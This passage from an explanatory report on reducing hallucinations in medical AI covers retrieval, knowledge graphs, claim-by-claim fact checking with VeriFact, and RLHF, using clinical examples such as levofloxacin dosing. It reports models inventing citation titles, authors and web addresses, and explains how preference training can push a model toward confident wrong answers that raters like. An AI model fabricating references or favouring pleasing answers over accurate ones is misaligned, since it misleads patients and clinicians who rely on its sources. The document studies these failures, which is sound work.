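Suppose a general passage on chest infections scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.2 for keywords, while the levofloxacin passage scores 0.6 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.4 on meaning and 0.6 on keywords, the totals are 0.48 and 0.54, so the levofloxacin passage ranks higher. If the weights were swapped, the totals would be 0.62 and 0.56, and the general passage would rank higher. Similarly, when the researchers put a weight of 0.6 on meaning, the search sometimes returned passages that were on the right topic but clinically less precise. With a weight of only 0.2, it missed suitable passages that used different words.

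Finally, the program puts the chosen passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer. Nothing in this step forces the model to use the passages, so it can still answer from what it learned in training. It can also copy a number from the wrong passage.

### What a knowledge graph can constrain

A knowledge graph is a database of entities, such as drugs and diseases, and the relations between them. It stores each fact as a triple, for example "levofloxacin – needs dose adjustment for – impaired kidney function". *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph of 1,637 entities and 2,077 relations built from pneumonia guidelines. The relations included which drugs guidelines recommend for a condition, which patients should not receive them, which drugs should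 not be combined and which bacteria each drug covers. Each triple was linked to its guideline paragraph so that a doctor could look up the source.

A text search finds the kidney exception only if the passage containing it ranks high enough. A graph search can start at levofloxacin and follow every dose-adjustment relation, so it can find the exception even if the question is worded quite differently.

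A graph also lets a program enforce hard rules. For example, the program could refuse to display any drug that the graph marks as unsuitable for a patient with a recorded allergy, whatever the model wrote. Zhang's system was less strict because it put the triples and rules written by doctors into the prompt, where the model could still fail to follow them.

The graph must also be accurate. If the software that builds it turns "avoid in severe kidney disease" into "avoid in kidney disease", the mistake can affect every later answer about the drug. Plain text may be more common partly because building a graph takes more work than splitting documents. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, found 67 studies of medical and nursing RAG systems, of which 36 used text alone and 17 used knowledge graphs.

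### Eighteen annotators and 200 questions

Most studies of RAG evaluate only the final answer. Kim and colleagues also examined the passages the search returned and those the model cited. They used 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without RAG, which gave 800 answers. Eighteen annotators with medical training made 80,502 judgments. The nine who graded the answers were all residents or clinical fellows.

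With RAG, the models received 16 passages per question from a collection typical of medical RAG systems. It contained PubMed articles, textbooks and other teaching material, nearly 30 million passages from Wikipedia, and fewer than a million from clinical guidelines.

The annotators compared the passages with a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that a complete answer needs. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant. The share was 28% for the patients' questions and 15% for the exam questions, whose long case histories made searching harder. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages for a question supported only about a third of its must-have statements.

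The models also chose poorly among the passages. Each question had about 3.5 relevant passages on average. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them and 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages.

RAG made the answers slightly worse on every measure. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
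| Statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o's largest drop, from 68% to 62% of answers without a factual error, amounts to 12 answers out of 200. Some of that could be chance, especially since the annotators agreed only moderately on which statements were correct (Krippendorff's α was 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The results are stronger evidence that ordinary RAG failed to help than that it did harm.

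Irrelevant passages seem to have misled Llama, the smaller model. Its statements were correct 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when they cited an irrelevant one, compared with 97.1% and 95.2% for GPT-4o. RAG can also cause omissions, even though people usually add it to fill gaps. When the search had found no support for a must-have statement, Llama covered the statement 44.8% of the time with RAG and 51.3% without it.

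Both models are now old, but a stronger model doesn't necessarily gain more from retrieval. On three sets of exam questions where GPT-4o already scored between 86% and 93%, adding passages lowered its accuracy, no matter how many the researchers supplied.

### Better results from small, matched collections

Prabha and colleagues obtained much better results with questions that patients might ask after surgery. They compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: unmodified, with RAG, fine-tuned, and fine-tuned with RAG. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples, here 450 questions answered by experts. The test had 120 questions about recovery or emergencies and 30 unrelated to surgery, which the system was supposed to decline. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each answer with a reference answer and scored hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

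| Version | Mean hallucination score | Right on relevant questions (of 120) | Declined unrelated questions (of 30) | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.3 | 102 | 0 | 562 |
| RAG | 1.4 | 110 | 27 | 113 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.3 | 109 | 30 | 105 |
| Both | 1.2 | 116 | 30 | 145 |

All three adapted versions had significantly lower hallucination scores than the baseline, but they did not differ significantly from one another. A clinician who scored the answers without knowing which version produced them reached nearly the same averages.

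The comparison was unfair to the baseline, however, as the researchers point out. Only the adapted versions had instructions to decline unrelated questions and to send emergencies for urgent care. The researchers also used the same unrelated and emergency questions when tuning the systems. If the baseline's answers to the 30 unrelated questions all received the worst score of 5, its other 120 answers would have averaged about 1.6, not far above the 1.4 for RAG. The baseline also wrote about five times as much, which gave it more room for statements that weren't in the reference answer. On the 120 relevant questions, only the combination of RAG and fine-tuning was significantly more accurate than the baseline.

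The knowledge base also suited the test unusually well because the reference answers came from the same source materials, so the result is hard to generalize. A hospital could reasonably try to create similar conditions by collecting a few hundred pages on the specific questions it expects.

An Oxford system shows more convincingly when retrieval is useful. Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026), in *An antibiotic chatbot*, connected a fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to the antibiotic guidelines of Oxford's university hospitals. These guidelines have to be local because common bacteria and their drug resistance vary from place to place. The model attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions, and a language model graded 87% of its answers fully correct. Without the guidelines, the same model was fully correct on 11%. A much stronger model, GPT-5.4, was fully correct on 46% of the 200 questions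 without them.

A doctor in Oxford needs the Oxford recommendation, and general medical knowledge can't replace it, even though some of GPT-5.4's answers may have been sensible by another hospital's standards. Kim and colleagues' questions mostly required widely published medical knowledge, much of which GPT-4o had already learned, so retrieval had less to add and was more likely to distract the model.

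### The guideline is missing or out of date

Even a good knowledge base can lead to wrong advice if it is out of date. If a hospital changed its recommended levofloxacin dose last month and nobody updated the collection, the system will give a doctor the old dose, which is now wrong, and accurately cite the old guideline for it.

Updating a collection is much easier than retraining a model, but someone must keep it current. Zhang and colleagues used a 2016 edition of a Chinese pneumonia guideline for patients treated between 2019 and 2024, and Prabha and colleagues gathered their sources in April 2025 for a paper that appeared in July 2026. These gaps don't mean the sources were out of date, but a system can't detect by itself whether newer advice exists elsewhere.

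Guidelines don't cover some clinical questions. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) presents a test made up of such questions, in which the system searches published case reports instead. Case reports can fill a gap, but each describes only one patient or a few, so they are weak evidence for choosing a dose.

When a system retrieves too little evidence to answer a question, it is safer for it to refuse. Eyre and colleagues included nine human-written questions that the Oxford guidelines didn't cover, and the chatbot recognized only five of them as out of scope. The postoperative test produced 27 refusals out of 30, but it was easier because the questions were unrelated to surgery and the prompt supplied the wording of the refusal. It is harder to notice that a guideline covers levofloxacin for pneumonia but not for the rarer infection a doctor is asking about.

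Kim and colleagues suggest that a future system might retrieve passages only when the model's knowledge seems insufficient. Retrieved passages would then distract strong models less often. However, the system would rely on the model's uncertainty, which does not reveal confident errors.

### The wrong passage ranks first

The collection may contain the right levofloxacin guideline, but the search may rank a passage about treating urinary infections, with a different dose, above it. Among the 200 annotated questions, the top passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam questions. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

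Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also brings in more wrong ones. Prabha and colleagues tried retrieving 10, 20 and 30 passages. With 10, the search occasionally missed relevant instructions, and with 30 the prompt sometimes contained repeated or conflicting information, so they chose 20. Changing the search program did not reliably solve the problem either. When Kim and colleagues replaced MedCPT with a traditional keyword search and with a newer embedding model, none of the three was best on every set of questions.

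Query rewriting worked better. The model first answers the question without help, reasoning step by step, and the system then searches with that draft instead of the question. A draft about levofloxacin might mention dosing intervals and kidney function, which would bring the search closer to the right passage. On one set of exam questions, the share of relevant passages rose from 13% to 32%, though a trained model rather than a doctor judged their relevance. The risk is that a confidently wrong draft may steer the search toward passages that fit the mistake.

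Their other fix was a filter, a second model that removes passages it judges irrelevant. GPT-4o, without special training, kept only 32% of the relevant passages, and 70% of what it kept was relevant. Llama, after training on 3,200 of the experts' labels, kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of what it kept was relevant. It still removed about a third of the relevant passages, which could include the only one with the kidney exception.

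Together, the two repairs raised Llama's accuracy from 67.2% to 76.2% on one set of exam questions, from 52.8% to 64.8% on another and from 13.6% to 21.8% on the hardest. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the last two sets but nothing on the three where it already did well. These results somewhat overstate the gains because they are the best from six choices of how many passages to keep. The tests were also multiple-choice, and doctors didn't grade free-text answers from the repaired system, so it isn't known whether the repairs would reverse the losses in factuality and completeness.

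### The model doesn't use the right passage

Even if the prompt includes the right guideline, the model may answer with a different dose that it saw often in training. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited just over a quarter.

The completeness of GPT-4o's answers depended on which passages it cited. When it cited a passage that supported a must-have statement, it covered the statement 71.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% without RAG. When such a passage was present but GPT-4o didn't cite it, coverage was 60.6%, compared with 65.3% without RAG. A filter may help here too, by leaving fewer irrelevant passages that GPT-4o could cite instead.

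Another repair is enforced citation, which requires the model to attach a source to what it writes. Kim and colleagues asked for numbered references and, where necessary, ran the model again until its answer had the right format. Even so, about 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's matched none of the passages that the search had returned. When the researchers looked for these extra references online, they couldn't confirm 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's, the latter being roughly three in ten of all Llama's references. Many of the unconfirmed references had invented titles or authors.

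A stricter system could automatically reject references that do not match any entry in the list of passages. It would still accept references to real but irrelevant passages, which made up more than half of GPT-4o's references. Catching those requires post-hoc fact checking, in which a person or program reads the cited passage and the sentence that cites it to see whether the passage supports the sentence.

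### A correct passage, applied to the wrong patient

The chatbot may also recommend the wrong dose even when it finds the current guideline, uses it and cites it properly. It tells the doctor to give 750 mg once a day, which is right for most patients with pneumonia but twice the recommended amount for this patient, whose clearance is 30. As with the penicillin allergy, only the patient's own record reveals the error.

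Two mistakes in the annotated evaluation were of this kind. Without RAG, GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/ml to be normal for the case. With RAG, it took an upper limit of 25 from a passage that didn't apply to the case and called the level abnormal. Another question was about the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. The model with RAG answered 400 mg, probably because several passages described studies that used 400 mg as the standard single dose. Those studies had other purposes and did not show that 400 mg was the safest.

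Chatbots have particular trouble with impaired kidney function. The Oxford chatbot did worse on complex cases, including those with impaired kidneys. *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* compared a chatbot with a hospital's antibiotic specialists. Evaluators rated 94% of the specialists' treatment recommendations as optimal but only 63% of the chatbot's. For how well the advice fitted the individual patient, 10% of the chatbot's ratings were "harmful" or "inadequate", against 1% of the specialists'. Wrong dose adjustments for kidney impairment were among the most common errors in the chatbot's harmful answers.

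The solution is to give the system the patient's data as well as the guideline. Zhang and colleagues supplied the admission notes and seven laboratory measures of liver and kidney function, along with the knowledge graph, the doctors' rules and the treatments of the five most similar past patients. Two experienced respiratory physicians decided what each patient should have received. The researchers then divided the number of drugs chosen by both the system and the physicians by the number chosen by either, a measure called the Jaccard index. If the system recommended two drugs and the physicians chose only one of them, the score was 0.5. A stricter version of the test also required the dose, frequency and route to match.

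With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the average score for 70 patients at the first hospital was 0.76 for the choice of drug and 0.71 when dosing was included. For 98 patients at a second hospital, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85. The results at a hospital where the system was not developed are encouraging, but the patients there were probably easier cases. Quinolones, the family that includes levofloxacin, made up 72% of the antibiotics at the second hospital and 53% at the first, and only 22% of the second group had liver or kidney problems, compared with 39% of the first.

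These scores also give every mismatch the same weight. Recommending an equally good alternative drug lowers the score as much as doubling a dose, so the 0.71 doesn't measure how many patients the advice could have harmed.

### What most evaluations leave out

A test of final answers can't show which of these failures caused a wrong dose. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical RAG systems published since the start of 2024 and tallied what they tested.

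| What the study did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the quality of retrieval separately | 47 of 157 | 30% |
| Checked answers against the retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 | 26% |
| Checked single claims, sentences or citations | 22 of 157 | 14% |
| Formally assessed safety | 45 of 157 | 29% |
| Tested the system in a workflow, prospectively or in use | 17 of 157 | 11% |

About 70% of the studies didn't measure whether the search had found the right material. Without that measurement, a team that gets a wrong answer can't tell whether to change the search, the filter or the model. The studies also provide little evidence about real use, since 89% of them took place entirely offline.

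The grading was often hard to assess as well. Only 26 of the 94 studies with human graders reported how well the graders agreed with one another. Language models acted as judges in 41 studies, and only 15 of these described any step to counter the judge's biases. In the postoperative comparison, for example, one Gemini model graded another and may have favoured its style, although a clinician's scores were similar.

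Knowledge graphs received even less scrutiny. Of the 27 studies in which a graph guided retrieval, only six tested whether the graph was correct and complete. In the other 21, an error in the graph, such as a wrong drug dose for patients with kidney disease, could have gone unnoticed unless a test question depended on it.

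## Post-hoc fact checking: VeriFact and the patient record

Post-hoc fact checking compares a finished text with a source, so it can catch even an error that a model would make every time. For text about a patient, the natural source is the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on that patient.

### How claim-by-claim checking works

A language model first splits the text into atomic claims, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. "She has diabetes and went home on metformin 500 mg twice a day" might become three claims, about the disease, the drug and the dose. A search program then fetches evidence for each claim, much as in retrieval-augmented generation. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, labels each claim based on its evidence. The system then reports or rewrites the claims that fail. Developers can also use the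 share of claims that pass as a reward in training.

The method comes from work on general text before 2025. FActScore scored biographies by the share of their claims that Wikipedia supported. SAFE checked claims with web searches, and RARR also edited the claims that failed the check.

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because a sentence can be partly right. If a sentence gives the correct diagnosis but the wrong dose of metformin, a judge that gives the whole sentence one label must either pass the wrong dose or reject the correct diagnosis.

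### VeriFact

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe VeriFact, a Stanford system that checks text about a patient against that patient's own notes. They tested it on the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that covers what happened during the stay.

VeriFact splits the summary into claims and the notes in the patient record into facts, which it stores in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts, along with the date and type of the note each one came from. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then labels the claim "Supported" if the record fully supports it, "Not Supported" if the record contradicts it or supports only part of it, or "Not Addressed" if the record doesn't mention it.

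In one model-written summary, about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection, VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 claims Supported. The summary attributed his intubation to worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so VeriFact labelled that claim Not Supported. It labelled a claim about vomiting Not Addressed. Both errors would be easy to miss, since the patient did have septic shock and nausea.

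With the best search method, VeriFact's agreement with clinicians on atomic claims rose from about 71% when it retrieved five facts to 88.8% when it retrieved 50, and was still rising at 50. If the search misses the note that supports a true claim, the judge will probably flag the claim, so a poor search mostly produces false alarms.

To test the labels, the researchers took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one by the original doctor and one by Llama. The researchers split both into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. All three disagreed on 478 statements, which additional clinicians settled. The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two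 and a half minutes per label. A typical model-written summary has 28 atomic claims, so checking the whole summary by hand at that speed would take over an hour.

The final dataset, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from several other judge models.

### Does VeriFact outperform clinicians?

VeriFact agreed with the reference labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. Chung and colleagues say this suggests that VeriFact checks text against a record better than the average clinician. These figures come from the preprint, and the journal NEJM AI published the final version in December 2025.

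However, the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. For model-written summaries, the corresponding figures are closer together on atomic claims and further apart on sentences.

| | VeriFact with the reference (%) | Clinicians with one another (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| Sentences | 92.7 | 84.7 |

The two columns also measure different things. VeriFact's labels were compared with a majority vote, but each clinician's were compared with those of one other clinician, who also makes mistakes. Suppose two clinicians label a claim Supported and the third doesn't. Two of the three pairs disagree, but only one of the three clinicians differs from the majority. A clinician therefore differs from the majority about half as often as from a colleague.

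By that rule, the average clinician would match the reference on about 94% of atomic claims and 92% of sentences. These estimates ignore the rare three-way splits and are slightly too high because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, they suggest that VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences and around five percentage points worse on atomic claims. This doesn't show that VeriFact was better than clinicians, but it is still impressive for an open model that any hospital can run on its own machines.

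### High agreement can hide missed errors

Most claims in a model-written summary are supported, so a checker can score well without finding many errors. The table compares three hypothetical checkers on a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported.

| Checker | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything Supported | 0 | 0 | 95.0 |
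| Cautious about flagging | 20 | 43 | 92.7 |
| Quick to flag | 45 | 68 | 92.7 |

The useless checker has the highest agreement. The other two match VeriFact's best score, although one misses 30 errors and the other five.

VeriFact recognized supported claims well but had trouble distinguishing Not Supported from Not Addressed. It tended to choose Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed, and it never used Not Addressed for sentences in model-written summaries. In the bile-duct case, it labelled a history of heart-muscle disease Not Supported because the retrieved notes didn't mention it, although that is the definition of Not Addressed. The difference matters because a doctor may need to correct a contradiction but may have good reason to keep new information.

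Merging the two labels into one, "unsupported", removes this problem and makes it possible to estimate how well VeriFact found errors. Chung and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, a version of agreement that corrects for chance. With two labels it is

AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = 2m(1 − m)

Here A is the plain agreement, E is the agreement expected by chance, and m is the share of claims marked unsupported, averaged over VeriFact and the reference.

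For atomic claims in model-written summaries, A was 0.893 and AC1 was 0.88, which makes E about 0.11 and m about 0.06. The shares of claims that VeriFact and the reference marked unsupported therefore add up to about 12%. The two disagreed on 10.7% of the claims, which accounts for nearly all of that 12%, so they marked few of the same claims unsupported. Because the published AC1 is rounded, the overlap could be as high as about 3% of all claims, but not higher. VeriFact and the reference therefore agreed on at most about one in five of the claims that either marked unsupported. VeriFact must have missed most of the unsupported claims, raised mostly false alarms, or both.

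On the doctors' own summaries, agreement was ten points lower, at 79.2%, with an AC1 of 0.61. By the same calculation, both sides marked about 27% of all claims as unsupported, which is more than half of those that either side marked. VeriFact was therefore much better at finding unsupported claims in these summaries, even though its overall agreement was lower. Such claims were common there because the doctors had used notes and conversations that MIMIC-III doesn't contain.

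Some of the disagreement probably arises because the clinicians differed among themselves. When at least one of the three labelled an atomic claim in a model-written summary Not Supported, their average agreement on it was only 34%. Excluding the claims that all three labelled Supported necessarily lowers this figure. But a two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, so all three can seldom have agreed that a claim was Not Supported. The clinicians' labels, which serve as the reference, are therefore least certain for the claims that matter most for safety.

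The judge can also be inconsistent. One claim was that a patient became confused because he had taken the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. The notes recorded the mix-up but attributed the confusion to infection. VeriFact labelled the claim Not Supported when the seven retrieved facts were listed by relevance, and Supported when they were listed by date. The order made little difference overall, but a later doctor might act on this kind of claim about cause.

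*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that doesn't use an LLM judge. It turns each statement into an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, then compares these with the patient record using fixed rules. The rules always give the same verdict on the same input, and an auditor can trace how each verdict was reached. They are better suited to checking a drug dose than the cause of a patient's confusion, and their coverage is still limited in rare or specialized fields.

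LLM judges remain attractive because they are fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of their use in healthcare, cites a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini graded summaries in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. Its scores agreed well with the physicians' scores, but grading the quality of a whole summary is a different task from finding a single wrong claim.

### Errors that pass the check

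VeriFact checks only the claims a summary makes, so an incomplete summary can still have every claim labelled Supported. In the VeriFact test, the model-written summaries had a median of 164 words, while the doctors' had 334. The doctors' extra sources explain part of the difference, but the program that wrote the model's summaries also compressed them heavily, and VeriFact could not show what this had removed.

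To find omissions, a checker has to start with the facts that a summary needs and look for each one in the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which presents a framework for evaluating discharge summaries, counts both omissions and hallucinations as factual errors. Checking for omissions is difficult because someone has to decide which facts each patient's summary needs.

VeriFact also misses errors already in the record, because it treats the record as true. Even if a later note corrects a mistake, the search may retrieve the old note and the judge may count it as support.

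Language models may add to these errors as they write more of the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had a model insert an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into MIMIC-III notes that had not mentioned it. Other models then wrote hospital-course summaries from the altered notes. When the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main disease, the main model tested repeated it in about 25% of cases, and five other models did so in 6% to 31%.

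The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores didn't reveal the change. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that the record gave no reason to consider 14 of the inserted diagnoses. Seven of these reached the summary, and five of those seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The sample is small and the errors were artificial, but a checker that used the altered notes would find each of these diagnoses in the record and could reasonably label it Supported.

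Splitting text into claims can also remove the context that made a claim true. One model-written summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an ultrasound of the heart, and said that they showed no sign of several conditions. From this, VeriFact extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. Advice can lose its conditions in the same way. "Give 750 mg once a day unless kidney function is poor" might become "Give 750 mg once a day", and a judge could find support for the shortened version in the guideline.

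Whole sentences keep more context, but about 20% of those from the doctors' summaries were not checkable statements, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. The sentences were often fragments or too vague. The quality of the atomic claims also depends on which model splits the text. *FactEHR*, a study of notes from three hospital systems, found that Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact used a later Llama model for this step.

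### From a flag to a correction

VeriFact flags statements but doesn't correct them. It explains each verdict, so a doctor can see that the intubation was for a procedure, but the doctor still has to read the flag, decide whether it is right and edit the summary. Editing can also make a later check less reliable. If the doctor adds something the patient said at the bedside, the record may not mention it, and VeriFact will then flag a true statement.

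Some systems also correct the errors they find. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that answers a medical question using retrieved passages, splits the answer into facts, and retrieves new passages to label each fact true or false. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times, then puts the corrected facts back into the answer.

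The loop saves work if the judge is right. But a false alarm can introduce a new error, because the system may rewrite a correct statement to fit an irrelevant passage. After three attempts, an answer may still contain a fact that failed the check, so the system needs a rule for deleting it or passing it to a person.

### SourceCheckup and public medical answers

People who ask a chatbot a medical question usually have no record to check the answer against, but many chatbots cite web pages. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to test whether the cited pages support the chatbots' statements. They ran seven models on 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 statement-source pairs.

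Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even with GPT-4o with web search, at the better end of this range, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers, because if they were scattered at random, only about 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported.

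In an earlier round with five models, the four without web search often invented web addresses, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. GPT-4 with search did not invent addresses, but the real pages it cited still didn't support many of its statements.

SourceCheckup measures whether a reader could confirm an answer from its sources, so some of the unsupported statements may still be true.

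Newer models can point to evidence more precisely. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model answered 222 questions and had to attach an exact quote to every clinical claim. A program checked the wording of the quotes, and an LLM judge assessed whether they alone supported the whole claim. The researchers also searched the same sections for better quotes. The table shows results for seven of the models as percentages of each model's claims.

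| Model | Has an exact quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The small models at the bottom often failed to produce an exact quote. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but usually too little, so its quotes supported only part of the claim. The same sections contained better quotes for nearly half of its claims, so its 37.1% score does not measure hallucination. For about 13% of its claims, though, the search found no full support.

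These results are better than SourceCheckup's, but the task was easier. The models worked from four trusted guidelines, and the researchers wrote the questions to be answerable from them. A chatbot that searches the open web must first find a good source.

Citations can do harm if readers take them as proof. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research showing that answers with more citations seem more credible whether or not the sources support them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Claim-by-claim checking can answer the first two, but the standard levofloxacin dose, quoted word for word from the guideline, would pass both tests even though it is unsuitable for the patient with poor kidney function.

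## Training on human feedback: ChatGPT's health answers and confident errors

Retrieval and fact checking depend on a source, and someone at home asking a chatbot about chest pain may not have one to provide. Training on human feedback changes the model itself, so it can improve any answer, even without a source. But it steers the model towards answers that people prefer, which are not always true.

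### How RLHF works

A freshly pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next and has three steps.

First, people compare the model's answers to the same question. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 5 mg. One answer gives 5 mg and adds several cautions, while the other gives 50 mg in a single clear sentence. A rater who doesn't know the drug may choose the second, and the data will include that choice but not the reason for it.

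Next, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to a large number of these comparisons. They usually assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the question, y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes the average, over all the comparisons, of

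loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the chance is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Lowering the loss therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize the average of

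r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

Even with the penalty, a slight preference can greatly change a model's confidence. The formula is maximized when each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If β is 0.1, scoring just 0.23 higher multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about ten. Suppose the model at first gave 60% to the 5 mg answer and 40% to the 50 mg answer. If raters slightly prefer how the 50 mg answer is written, and it scores 0.23 higher as a result, its odds go from 40:60 to about 400:60. The model now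 gives the wrong dose a probability of 87%, although the raters supplied no evidence about the dose.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the formula for the best model also works in reverse: apart from a term that cancels in any comparison, the reward of an answer equals β ln(π/π_ref). Putting this into the reward model's loss gives

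loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods have largely replaced the older procedure, according to *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Raters reward what they can recognize

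People can quickly see whether an answer is clear, detailed and confident, but checking whether it is true takes knowledge or time. Comparisons therefore train a model to be accurate only when the raters know the facts or look them up. A pharmacist would reject the 50 mg answer at once, while someone who has never heard of the drug could judge only how it reads.

Some qualities that raters like can make errors worse. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to reward assertive answers, which would teach a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. Some developers avoid this problem by rewarding facts that a program has checked.

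Expert raters reduce the problem, and unlike most fact checkers, they can also mark an answer down for what it leaves out. Human feedback is therefore one of the few remedies that can address omissions as well as false statements.

### OpenAI's physician programme

OpenAI has made the largest documented use of expert feedback in health. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026). OpenAI works with over 260 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, who had by then reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. The physicians judge whether a response is accurate, complete and suitably cautious, and describe what a better one would do.

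OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May 2026, above the physicians and the older models. It also found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed a warning sign or failed to ask for information it needed.

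This is strong evidence that physicians like the model's answers, and the panel was much better able than ordinary raters to notice errors. But its members could still have favoured a thorough, well-organized style. OpenAI doesn't describe the panel as blind, so they may have known or guessed which answers came from a model.

The other main result comes from automated monitoring of ChatGPT's health responses in real use. The share of responses flagged for at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. At ChatGPT's scale, that could spare a very large number of people a false statement. But the announcement gives only the relative change, so the share could have fallen from 10% of responses to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. The size of the fall also depends on what the monitors can detect, and a monitor that reads only the conversation can't detect that the advice contradicts the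 patient's chart.

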